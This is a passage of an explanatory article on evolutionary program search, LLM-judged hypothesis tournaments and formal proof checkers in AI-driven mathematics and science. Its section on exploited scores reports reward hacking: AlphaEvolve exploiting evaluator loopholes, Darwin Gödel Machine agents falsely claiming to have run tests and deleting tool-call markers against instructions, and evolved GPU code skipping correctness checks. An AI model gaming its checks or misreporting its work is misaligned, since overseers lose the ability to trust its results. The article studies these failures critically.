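Google DeepMind introduced FunSearch in 2023. A language model rewrote a short Python function, a program scored each version, and the best versions went into later prompts. One task was the cap set problem, which is to find the largest set of points with no three on a line in a grid with three positions per dimension. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points; the previous record was 496.

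AlphaEvolve succeeded FunSearch in May 2025. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) compare the two systems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*. FunSearch evolved at most 20 lines of Python and needed millions of samples from the model, while AlphaEvolve evolves whole files with hundreds of lines of code in any language and needs thousands of samples. FunSearch had to score each program within 20 minutes on one processor, but AlphaEvolve's evaluator can run for hours on many. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) called the drop in samples remarkable and hoped for an explanation.

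An AlphaEvolve user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator, a script that runs a program and returns a score. The system then repeats a cycle in which it puts some of the better programs from a database into a prompt, Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, and the evaluator tests and scores the results. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), only correct programs with top scores go back into the database. The system can also keep separate populations, called islands, or reserve places for programs of different length and complexity, so that one early success does not crowd out every other approach.

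### One generation of a packing problem

*Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) explains the method with circle packing. Suppose the task is to fit five equal circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make them as large as possible. Each program proposes five centres $c_i=(x_i,y_i)$. The checker rejects malformed output and otherwise returns the largest radius at which no circle crosses a wall or another circle:

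$$r=\min\Bigl\{\min_i\,\min(x_i,\,1-x_i,\,y_i,\,1-y_i),\ \ \tfrac12\min_{i<j}\lVert c_i-c_j\rVert\Bigr\}$$

The starting program puts the circles in a row, and the model writes three variations on it. The candidates are invented, but their scores follow from the formula.

| Layout | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five in a row (the starting program) | 0.100 | already in the database |
| A row of three and a row of two | 0.167 | added |
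| Four near the corners, one in the middle | 0.200 | added; now the best |
| Four large circles and no fifth | – | rejected |

In the next generation, the prompt includes the program that scored 0.200. If the model moves the four outer circles slightly inwards, the score reaches 0.207, the maximum for five circles. Without the checker's rule that counts the circles, the rejected layout would have scored 0.250 and ranked first, and later programs would have repeated its fault.

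Georgiev and colleagues mostly used a more powerful version, which they call search mode. Each evolving program searches for a layout within a time limit, such as 100 seconds, rather than proposing one directly, and is scored on the best layout it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a search through millions of layouts that takes little compute.

### How much pressure evolution applies

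The factor-of-$n$ limit on best-of-n does not apply to evolutionary search, because each program the search keeps changes later prompts. One of AlphaEvolve's programs for finding faster ways to multiply matrices needed 15 successive changes, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025). If each change independently had a 1% chance of appearing in a sample, the probability of one sample containing all 15 would be $10^{-30}$. A search that kept each change as soon as it appeared would need about 1,500 samples on average.

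This calculation assumes that every change raises the score, since the evaluator would otherwise discard it. Users therefore try to write scores that reward partial progress. When Georgiev and colleagues searched for cylinders that all touch one another, a score based on the distances between cylinders made the search faster and more successful than a count of touching pairs.

### Results in mathematics

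According to Google DeepMind's announcement, AlphaEvolve was applied to more than 50 open problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. In the kissing problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping, it arranged 593 spheres in 11 dimensions, one sphere more than the previous record.

The best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of single numbers. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe it in *AlphaEvolve* as the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's algorithm for complex matrices, which needs 49. Davis doubts its practical value because it uses complex numbers even for real matrices, and one complex multiplication takes three real multiplications. By Davis's count, multiplying real matrices this way takes between 50 and 144 real multiplications. Davis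 also notes that the new record for the spheres narrows the range very little, because the best proven upper bound is 868.

Both objections are about how much the results matter, not whether they are correct. Anyone can check that 593 spheres do not overlap. For problems like this, the proxy score is almost the same as the quality people want, so heavy optimisation does little harm if the checker has no errors.

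### Programs running in Google's data centres

Google DeepMind also says that AlphaEvolve found a job-scheduling rule that had recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources for over a year. Another program it found sped up one of Gemini's core calculations by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the system also reduced excess storage writes in the Spanner database by 20% and found cache rules in two days instead of months. Outsiders cannot check these figures, but a gain that lasts a year in production is better evidence than a high score during the search.

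The scheduling rule is ordinary code that engineers can read, and it assigns jobs without running a language model or an evaluator. The evaluator ran earlier, during AlphaEvolve's search, so the 0.7% doesn't measure how often evaluators run. It does show that an error in a scoring function could spread widely, because Google may use one program from a single search billions of times.

### AlphaEvolve as a product

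Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025) announced a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025, in *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud*. Google opened the service to all its cloud customers on 9 July 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*). Customers write the evaluator and can run it on their own machines. Their software requests candidate programs from Google, scores them and sends back the scores.

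Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* lists evaluation among the states that each candidate passes through, so in this product the evaluator runs on every candidate that the model finishes.

The payment company Klarna explored nearly 6,000 programs in three weeks and says it doubled the throughput of a training pipeline. Coolblue, an electronics retailer, reports that the error in its demand forecasts fell by more than 5% after 200 iterations. Its score combined accuracy over 7 and 28 days with a strict penalty for forecasting too little demand, because running out of stock was the costlier mistake. At JetBrains, which makes programming tools, engineers still choose the benchmark, review what the search finds and decide whether to release it.

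### A tournament with a model as judge

Google's AI co-scientist, introduced in February 2025, uses a judge model to evaluate hypotheses because no program can calculate the value of a hypothesis such as one about leukaemia. A scientist states a research goal, and several agents built on Gemini write and review hypotheses. The judge then compares the hypotheses in pairs. It simulates a debate among scientists before deciding between the leading ones and gives weaker ones a single, quicker comparison.

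The system turns these verdicts into Elo ratings, the method that chess federations use to rank players. If hypotheses $A$ and $B$ have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the predicted chance that $A$ wins is $E_A$, and the rating changes after the match as follows:

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}\qquad\qquad R_A'=R_A+K\,(S_A-E_A)$$

Here $S_A$ is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and $K$ limits how much one match can change a rating. A new hypothesis that starts at 1,200 has a predicted 36% chance of beating one rated 1,300. If the judge prefers the new hypothesis, then with $K=32$ it gains $32\times0.64\approx20$ points, and its opponent loses the same number. Other agents then refine or combine the hypotheses with the highest ratings, and the new versions join the tournament.

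Apart from its scale, the formula for $E_A$ is the one developers use to train reward models on human preferences. In effect, the tournament fits a small reward model for one research goal while the system runs, with a judge in place of the human labellers. The tournament both selects ideas and steers the search, since the system uses the ratings to choose which ideas to develop further.

### Ratings, experts and laboratory tests

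Google's researchers tested the ratings on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers. Answers with higher ratings were more often right, and on the hardest subset the top-rated answer was right 78.4% of the time. This is evidence that the judge can recognise correct answers to exam questions, which is much easier than recognising a fruitful research idea. The researchers also found that ratings rose as the system used more computation. That finding is less convincing because the same judge sets the ratings, so the rise may only mean that later hypotheses fit that judge's criteria better.

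For 11 research goals, specialists preferred the co-scientist's proposals to those of several single models, rating them on average 3.64 for novelty and 3.09 for impact on five-point scales. These ratings compare systems, so we can't tell from them whether specialists would have ranked the co-scientist's own hypotheses in the same order as the tournament did.

Several drugs that the system suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia inhibited the growth of leukaemia cells in the laboratory. Two of them, binimetinib and pacritinib, already had supporting preclinical evidence, while KIRA6 was a newer idea. Specialists helped choose which suggestions to test, so the experiments cannot separate the judge's skill from theirs. A proper test of the ratings would also need low-rated suggestions for comparison.

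Another test concerned pieces of DNA that move between species of bacteria. The co-scientist's explanation was that these elements take tails from many different viruses. A team at Imperial College London had reached the same explanation but not yet published it. But the team had reported in a 2023 paper that the elements take virus tails, so the step left for the co-scientist was real but much smaller.

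Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026), on the work that *Nature* published in May 2026, similarly calls the hypotheses largely straightforward, of the form "this drug will work for that". It notes that all the data came from biology, although Google expects the system to work in physics too, and stresses that researchers regularly use their own judgement to direct the system. Google DeepMind (2026) now offers the system to individual researchers through an experimental tool called Hypothesis Generation.

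### Sakana AI and its successors

The Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners have applied evolution to coding agents. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a system that keeps an archive of agents, picks a parent from it, has the parent modify its own code, and tests the result on coding tasks. Over 80 rounds, the share of SWE-bench tasks solved rose from 20% to 50%. The agents could not change how the system kept the archive or chose parents.

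Sakana also built a tree search that calls several companies' models. At each step it uses the scores so far to decide whether to request a new answer or improve an old one, and which model to call. In 2025 the company tested it on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another from a few example pairs. The models wrote programs, and each program's score was the share of example pairs it reproduced.

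With up to 250 calls per puzzle, the search reached about 30% coverage, meaning it produced at least one correct program for that share of the puzzles. It solved far fewer when it could submit only one or two answers. A program can fit every example and still apply the wrong rule to the test grid, so a perfect score on the examples did not identify the right program.

*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which scores an agent by how well its descendants perform, because an agent that performs well itself may be a poor starting point for further changes. Hyperagents lets the system edit the procedure it uses to modify itself, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). When such a system can rewrite more of itself, its developers have to take more care to prevent it from changing how it is scored.

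### When the search exploited its score

Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a constraint only at certain points when it should hold everywhere. For example, if a function must never fall below zero but the evaluator tests it at only 1,000 places, the search can find a function that scores better by dipping below zero between them. Other loopholes came from unreliable answers by cheap language models used within an experiment.

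Terence Tao, a mathematician on the project, has described a geometry problem in which AlphaEvolve had to find a polygon where every corner has four others at the same distance from it. The first evaluator treated distances as equal if they differed by less than a tiny tolerance, and AlphaEvolve placed many corners at almost the same spot, where the differences were too small for the evaluator to detect. Tao recommends using exact arithmetic and assuming the worst when scoring uncertain measurements.

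A later project, *Improving the matrix multiplication exponent with modern optimization and AlphaEvolve* (2026), took that precaution. Its search used scores computed with ordinary rounded arithmetic to guide thousands of steps. The researchers then converted the solution to fractions and recalculated every quantity exactly, rounding each logarithm in the direction that could not make the result look better than it was. They used this stricter score to decide what to publish. Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush (2026), in *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification*, go further by pairing teams of agents with machine-checked proofs.

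In the Darwin Gödel Machine, part of the evaluator depended on code that the agents could edit. Some agents claimed to have run tests when they had not. Sakana tried to reduce this by scoring agents on whether their logs contained special markers left by real tool calls. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that printed the markers, although it had been instructed not to change them. The researchers found out because they kept a record of every change in each agent's ancestry. If a separate program had recorded the tool calls, the agent would have gained nothing by deleting the markers.

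In February 2025 Sakana announced a system that evolved low-level programs for graphics processors and claimed that many ran 10 to 100 times faster than the standard versions. Users reran the code and found that one of the programs claimed to be faster was slower. The system had evolved some programs that exploited a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory, which let them avoid the check on whether their output was correct. Sakana acknowledged the error, strengthened the evaluation and revised its claims.

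### Why a judge is harder to repair

In each of these cases someone could point to the faulty line or missing check and fix it, but no one can trace a judge's mistake to a line of code in this way. If a hypothesis wins its matches because it is better written, the transcript will still look like a record of sound preferences, and only an experiment, perhaps months later, will reveal the mistake.

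*EvoScientist* (2026) describes a system that uses an Elo tournament to rank research ideas by novelty, feasibility, relevance and clarity. A Gemini model then compared the winners with ideas from four rival systems and preferred EvoScientist's for novelty 82.5% of the time and for feasibility 64.2% of the time. But the paper also notes that the search and the tournament favour more explicit ideas, which makes differences in presentation easier to assess. The model that chose the ideas and the model that graded them may therefore both have rewarded polished presentation.

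Faster generation makes validation more pressing. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), which is based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, the biggest question for science funders is how to validate the coming wave of AI-generated ideas. A user with a computable score can run a longer search and still check the winner easily, whereas a longer search that relies on a judge produces more hypotheses that only a laboratory can test.

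### Failed runs, human effort and cost

Davis complained in June 2025 that Google DeepMind had published only the 13 problems on which AlphaEvolve set a record and had not identified the others it tried. Davis also asked how much human time, how much computation and how many attempts with different settings the results took. These omissions matter because trying many settings and reporting the best result is a further round of selection, and readers cannot allow for it without knowing the number of attempts.

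Georgiev and colleagues supplied part of the answer five months later. They describe all 67 problems they tried, including some on which AlphaEvolve fell short of known results. On one simple problem, many runs with the cheapest model beat the published record for a few dollars in total, but that model failed on a harder problem. Scoring programs can also take more computing than writing them. In the work on the matrix multiplication exponent, evaluating one candidate took about five hours on a graphics processor.

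Reports of human effort differ widely. Georgiev and colleagues say that preparing a problem took a few hours on average. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led it to valid solutions. Both could be true if the first figure covers writing an evaluator and the second covers working out what it should measure. Small hints can also matter a great deal. On one problem about sets of points, AlphaEvolve found only weak constructions until the researchers told it that a better size was possible. It then improved at once and eventually reached that size.

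Google's commercial reports are much less informative. The July 2026 announcement presents 16 organisations, three of which state how many programs or iterations their search involved. None gives a cost or mentions a failed AlphaEvolve run, and Google does not say how many other customers tried the service. Some of the gains may also be smaller than they appear. Google DeepMind reported a 10% gain in accuracy for the advertising company WPP in May, but WPP itself gave a range of 5–10% in July, depending on the use. If a company measures its improvement on the same data that guided the search, the optimizer's curse also applies, and the gain will probably shrink on new data.

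Even complete usage figures from Google would leave out similar systems run by others, and anyone can run one. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source version, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

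## Proof checkers and symbolic engines in mathematical systems

The evolutionary searches found loopholes partly because someone had to write a new scoring program for each problem. In formal mathematics, one program can check proofs of any theorem. Systems that look for formal proofs show what happens when an intensive search uses an evaluator that almost never accepts a wrong answer.

### What Lean checks

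Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. Users build proofs from tactics, which are commands for particular kinds of proof goal, and from Mathlib, a library of mathematical results in Lean (*Machine-Verifying Toom-Cook Multiplication with Integer Evaluation Points*, 2026).

Tactics are complicated programs and may have bugs. These do little harm, because a tactic has to produce a complete low-level proof, which a small separate program, the kernel, checks against the rules of logic. In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) state the general principle that if an untrusted program finds a proof and a small trusted one checks it, an error in the finder can make the check fail but cannot get a false statement accepted. The finder can therefore be a language model that often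 makes things up.

False positives are still possible in a few ways. The kernel could have a bug. A proof can rely on an extra axiom, an assumption that its author added without proof. It can also contain the word "sorry", which Lean accepts, with a warning, in place of a missing proof. A harness can automatically check for added axioms and "sorry", and it can run a second, independently written kernel.

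Suppose the goal is to prove that $a\le b+1$ for whole numbers $a$ and $b$, given that $a\le b$. A model proposes two possible first steps, and Lean accepts one of them.

| Goal | Proposed step | Lean's response |
|---|---|---|
| $a\le b+1$ | Use the assumption as it stands | Rejected: it is about $b$, not $b+1$ |
| $a\le b+1$ | Use the lemma that $x\le y$ implies $x\le y+1$ | Accepted; the goal becomes $a\le b$ |
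| $a\le b$ | Use the assumption as it stands | Accepted; no goals remain |

Lean checks whether a step is legal, not whether it helps. For example, it would let the model replace the goal $a\le b+1$ with two others, $a\le 0$ and $0\le b+1$, because together they imply it. But $a\le 0$ is false unless $a$ is zero, so that branch usually can't be proved. Ten legal steps at each of 20 points give $10^{20}$ possible sequences, so many provers use a trained network to estimate which goals are worth pursuing. A bad estimate wastes time or makes the search fail, but it cannot make the system return a false theorem as long as the kernel decides what counts as a proof.

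### AlphaGeometry

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry pairs a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives new facts from known ones by fixed rules. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a triangle in which sides AB and AC are equal. The task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine first deduces everything it can without reaching a proof. The language model then proposes a new point D, the midpoint of BC. Triangles ABD and ACD now have three matching sides, so the engine can deduce that the angles at B and C are equal.

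AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 problems from past International Mathematical Olympiads (IMO). Its symbolic engine alone solved 14, and the best earlier program had solved 10. The search kept up to 512 candidate lines of construction at a time, but it still solved 21 problems when it kept only eight. A later version, AlphaGeometry 2, solved 42 of 50 IMO problems.

Google DeepMind trained AlphaGeometry's language model to imitate synthetic proofs, without reinforcement learning. There was therefore no training reward to keep using at inference, but a verifier still runs on every problem AlphaGeometry attempts.

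### AlphaProof

AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean across algebra, number theory and other fields (Hubert, Mehta, Sartran et al., 2026, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*). A network proposes tactics and estimates how far each remaining goal is from a proof. A tree search modelled on AlphaZero's selects which goals to expand, and Lean runs every tactic.

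To create training problems for AlphaProof, a language model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million formal statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and learned from the attempts that Lean accepted. Many translations were inaccurate, but this mattered little because AlphaProof could still practise on them.

For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains while solving them. A language model writes many variants of the problem, such as special cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on these before and between attempts at the original. For example, if the task is to prove something for every whole number, a variant might be to prove it only for even numbers.

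At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved a fourth. Their combined 28 points out of 42 would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. Comparing this score with contestants' scores overstates the systems' performance, because people translated the problems into Lean by hand and AlphaProof needed two to three days for each of its solutions, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems.

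While AlphaProof works on a hard problem, it practises on variants of that problem, computes its training reward and uses it to update its weights. This contradicts even the narrowest version of the premise that deployed systems compute no reward at inference. Few systems optimise harder on a single request, but nearly all of that optimisation is towards proofs that the proof checker's kernel will accept, so it does not make the answers less reliable.

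### Provers since 2025

Two other companies built systems that each produced formal proofs for five of the six 2025 IMO problems. In the terms used for coding agents, Harmonic's Aristotle uses Lean to steer. It searches step by step through a tree of Lean proof states, and a second component drafts lemmas in ordinary language and translates them into Lean (Achim, Best and colleagues, *Aristotle*, 2025). ByteDance's Seed-Prover uses Lean in a loop, writing whole proofs and revising them with the help of Lean's error messages and the lemmas it has already proved.

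*Seed-Prover* (2025) reports large gains over earlier provers at its medium compute setting. At the heaviest setting, the system works on one problem for days and tries to prove thousands of conjectures about it.

| Benchmark | Seed-Prover | Previous best |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F test set (school competitions) | 99.6% | 92.2% |
| PutnamBench (an undergraduate competition) | 331 of 657 | 86 of 657 |
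| CombiBench (combinatorics) | 30% | 10% |

By December 2025, ByteDance had reported that version 1.5 of its prover scored 88% on PutnamBench. Lean now has a public leaderboard for harder problems, and Axiom Math's prover ranks first with 264 solved. The leaderboard ranks outside submissions by the number of problems solved, so it does not compare provers at equal computation.

Aristotle is open to the public. *Using Aristotle API for AI-Assisted Theorem Proving in Lean 4* (2026) lists an API and a Python library. A user can send a file with unproved lemmas, and Aristotle tries to fill in the proofs without changing the rest of the code. Every such request involves the checker, so the rate of evaluator use among Aristotle's users is close to 100%. However, these users are a specialised group, since few people who ask a chatbot about mathematics want an answer in Lean.

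*LeanMarathon* (2026) compares its own prover with Aristotle on two research papers. Both systems received the papers along with formal statements of the results to prove. On the first paper, Aristotle ran for 40 hours and returned 751 lines, with gaps in place of the two deepest parts of the argument. On the second, it ran for 24 hours and left the only theorem unproved. LeanMarathon completed both, in 8,513 and 3,988 lines. The comparison deserves some caution because LeanMarathon's developers ran it. Aristotle's failures were at least easy to see, because each gap contained the word "sorry", whereas a gap that a judge overlooks in a written proof is left unmarked.

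### Verifiers for written proofs

Mathematicians mostly write proofs in ordinary language, and several developers have trained or prompted models to check such proofs directly. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a verifier that scores a proof 0, 0.5 or 1 and lists its faults. The verifier could give the right score while inventing faults, so DeepSeek trained another model to check whether the faults were real. DeepSeek then used the verifier's scores as the reward for a model that writes proofs and grades its own work.

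On the hardest problems, that model first writes 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It keeps the proofs with the best average scores, revises them using the criticism, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 checks. DeepSeek reports that the model solved five of the six IMO problems from 2025 and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an American undergraduate contest. As with AlphaProof, the system's objective at inference is very close to its training reward, but a learned grader replaces the kernel.

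If the checks err independently and each detects a given flaw only 5% of the time, a proof with that flaw has a 4% chance of passing all 64. But a flaw that the model does not recognise escapes every check, as with the repeated readings in Cursor's Bugbot, and a search over many drafts tends to favour proofs with such flaws.

According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Codex found no error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a question about elliptic curves that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify, a tool built for refereeing papers, then found one, though it ran on the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It also suggested fixes for the three places the error affected. The notes present this as a success story for OSVerify, so this case can't be used to estimate how often the tool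 misses errors.

In Google DeepMind's Aletheia, one part of the agent writes a proof in ordinary language, another criticises it, and a third revises it until the critic approves. The company ran Aletheia on 700 open questions from a collection of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. People graded 200 of the answers the critic had approved and found that 137 were fundamentally wrong. Assuming the critic rejected no valid answers, it approved about a fifth of the invalid ones. Most attempts on open problems fail, so even that error rate left more wrong answers than right ones among those approved.

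### Olympiad gold without a formal checker

In July 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six IMO problems in ordinary language. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) reports that the model worked without tools, in the same two 4.5-hour sessions as the contestants, and that former medallists graded its answers. Without tools, it could not have used Lean, but it may still have used a judge to compare several drafts. OpenAI said it had scaled up computation at inference but did not explain how, and The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* mentions hints of a multi-agent system. Google DeepMind also reached gold that year, using a version of Deep Think, its parallel mode.

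*Mathematicians Question AI Performance at International Math Olympiad*, a mathematics professor's essay in Today Headline, points out that models at this level often use best-of-n with themselves as the judge, which human contestants cannot do. The IMO's president said that the organisation could not validate the companies' methods or how much computation they used.

Tests of a public model give a clearer picture of how much a checking loop can add. In a test by the site MathArena, Gemini 2.5 Pro produced no completely correct solutions to the 2025 IMO problems. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, Huang and Yang (2025) had the same model write a solution, look for faults and revise it until it passed several checks. They reported five correct solutions, but they gave short hints on two of the problems, such as to try induction, and graded the results themselves, so the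 loop may not account for all of the improvement. MathArena had already selected among drafts in its test, which suggests that specific criticism helped more than choosing the best attempt.

Research problems are harder to grade, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten such problems. Staff passed drafts between the model and ChatGPT for checking and, for some problems, picked the best of a few attempts. OpenAI initially thought one answer was probably right, but came to believe it was wrong after outside mathematicians examined it.

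Products may also use checks of this kind. Scientific American reports that companies and academics use other language models to check a base model's work, give it feedback and prompt it to keep trying. The magazine describes ChatGPT-5.5 Pro as several models combined in one opaque system, a stronger claim than OpenAI's own description, which refers to parallel computation.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

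On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. They came from about 4,000 problems. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), 127 of the solved problems, or about a third, came with code that a computer could check.

Lean probably entered the process after the model had found its proofs. If the search had required a proof that passed Lean, every result would have had a formal proof from the start. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that OpenAI promised to add formal proofs as they became available, and the repository has since had them for about 42% of the main results. OpenAI had also worked in this order with a batch of ten results in August. Thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra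 Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes the company's account, in which people prepared manuscripts from the arguments with the model's help and the model formalised them afterwards. Lean does act in a loop during formalisation, but on a translation of a finished argument.

It is less clear whether a judge took part in the search. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says most results followed one fixed procedure, which on average used as much computation as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from one prompt to one agent. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* quotes MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland, who would treat that claim as unverified until others can replicate the results with the model. OpenAI did not publish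 the prompts, which could have told the agent to criticise its own drafts. A person or program also had to decide which of the 4,000 attempts were worth releasing.

That sorting let errors through. OpenAI warns in its repository that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", and it withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a sign error that invalidated the central argument of one manuscript and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI revised 14 more, in some cases to repair proofs. A faithful Lean version of the argument would have exposed the sign error before publication. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought that OpenAI should have started by announcing the manuscripts that had Lean proofs.

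Independent checking has been slow. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a Lean proof. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that Sutherland expected most of the results to be right or repairable, but thought some of the proofs without Lean versions would contain errors, possibly serious ones. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* reports that OSVerify found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after revision.

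*What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) is the broadest survey, covering 38 of the most prominent families. Xie labels 19 as having a Lean proof of the main result, but inspected two of those only in part. Another five had formal proofs only of supporting or related results. Xie used AI models to read the files and did not run Lean on any of them, so the labels show what OpenAI supplied, not whether it compiles. The settings Xie inspected also left out an optional recheck by a second kernel.

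Xie's list of dependencies shows how an error could spread again. One manuscript claims that no algorithm can decide whether a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. It relies on another manuscript in the release, and neither has a Lean proof.

OpenAI has left people to judge its largest claim since then. On 26 October, it announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a committee of five physicists is holding back the 1,147-page proof until convinced it is correct.

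### Proving something other than what was meant

A Lean proof guarantees only the formal statement that Lean checks. Lean gives the smallest member of an empty set of whole numbers the value 0, because every expression must have a value. Suppose a mathematician wants to show that the smallest whole number with some rare property is below 1,000. If no number has the property, the intended claim is false, but the formal version is true, since 0 is below 1,000. Eigner and colleagues mention this default as a known trap. They also cite a translation that changed "odd" to "prime" and still compiled.

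Such errors appear in large projects too. A 2026 project by Rammal and colleagues translated 26 textbooks into Lean and relied mostly on other AI models to check that the translations kept the original meaning. Eigner and colleagues cite a finding that many of the formal statements were wrong.

Sometimes a formal statement matches the problem as written, but not the problem its author intended. In November 2025, Aristotle proved a version of problem 124 in the Erdős collection, about writing numbers as sums of distinct powers. The wording let the number 1 count as a power of each base, which made the problem far easier than the one Erdős and at least two colleagues had studied. The harder version stayed open. Proofs in ordinary language have the same weakness. Of the 200 answers from Aletheia, 63 were valid, but only 13 of those answered the question as the mathematicians understood it.

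A formal proof can also establish the right theorem by a different argument from the one in its accompanying paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative for $x\ge-1$. The proof wrongly factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which gives $-1$ at $x=0$ instead of 1. Asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true, but Lean's acceptance is not evidence that the original proof was valid.

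Bastounis and colleagues found the same pattern in OpenAI's September 2026 proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down. One lemma in the paper controls $m$ derivatives of a function using $m+4$ derivatives of another, while the closest Lean theorem needs $m+5$. Elsewhere, the Lean code proves a different bound from the paper's, by a different method. Hansen still thinks the code contains a real solution, according to Hindustan Times, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians believe the 166-page paper is technically correct but find it very hard to learn from. Readers of the paper can rely on its main theorem more safely than on its individual lemmas.

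The loop encourages this drift. If a harness sends a translation back until Lean accepts it, a model that repairs or replaces the argument succeeds just as well as one that translates it faithfully. Coding agents can likewise pass a test suite without doing what the user asked. Translating the Lean proof back into English is not a reliable check, because that translation can be unfaithful too. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. This is a worst-case result, and most definitions in a given paper may be easy to check, but it means that no automatic audit can cover everything.

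For an ordinary theorem, a person only has to check that the formal statement and the definitions it uses match what the author intended, because the kernel checks the proof. To help with this, Eigner and colleagues suggest automatically changing one assumption or constant in the formal version and running the kernel again. If the proof still passes when the change should have broken it, the formal statement probably doesn't match the intended one.

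## Prices, token counts and forecasts of the share of inference spent on selection

Prices limit how often a company can afford to select among outputs, but they do not show how often companies do so. A company with a billion users has to consider the cost of every extra draft, while a theorem prover can run for days on one theorem because few people request proofs.

### What another draft buys

The number of generated tokens grows in proportion to the number of drafts $n$, while the quality of the chosen draft grows far more slowly. In the jointly normal case described earlier, going from one draft to four raises the average top score by 1.03 standard deviations, going from four to 16 adds 0.74, and going from 16 to 64 adds 0.58.

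Let $a_n$ be the average top score among $n$ drafts, $\rho$ the correlation between score and quality, $c$ the cost of a draft, and $v$ what one standard deviation of quality is worth to the operator. Another draft pays for itself as long as

$$v\,\rho\,(a_{n+1}-a_n)>c$$

Suppose a draft costs one cent and $\rho=0.5$. The second draft is worth buying if $v$ is above about 3.5 cents, the fifth if it is above 15 cents, and the seventeenth only if it is above 70 cents. Someone who sells everyday chat for a flat monthly fee will therefore generate far fewer drafts than someone designing a drug.

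Total cost can grow more slowly than $n$ when the prompt is long, because all the drafts share it. For GPT-6 Sol, a mid-priced model, OpenAI charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Input tokens stored for reuse cost $2.50 per million the first time and $0.20 each time they are read again. If a user sends 100,000 tokens of code and wants a 2,000-token patch, one attempt costs 22 cents. Four attempts cost 39 cents, or 1.8 times as much, if the last three reuse the stored prompt. Reuse saves almost nothing when the prompt is short and the answer is long.

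### The price of a Pro answer

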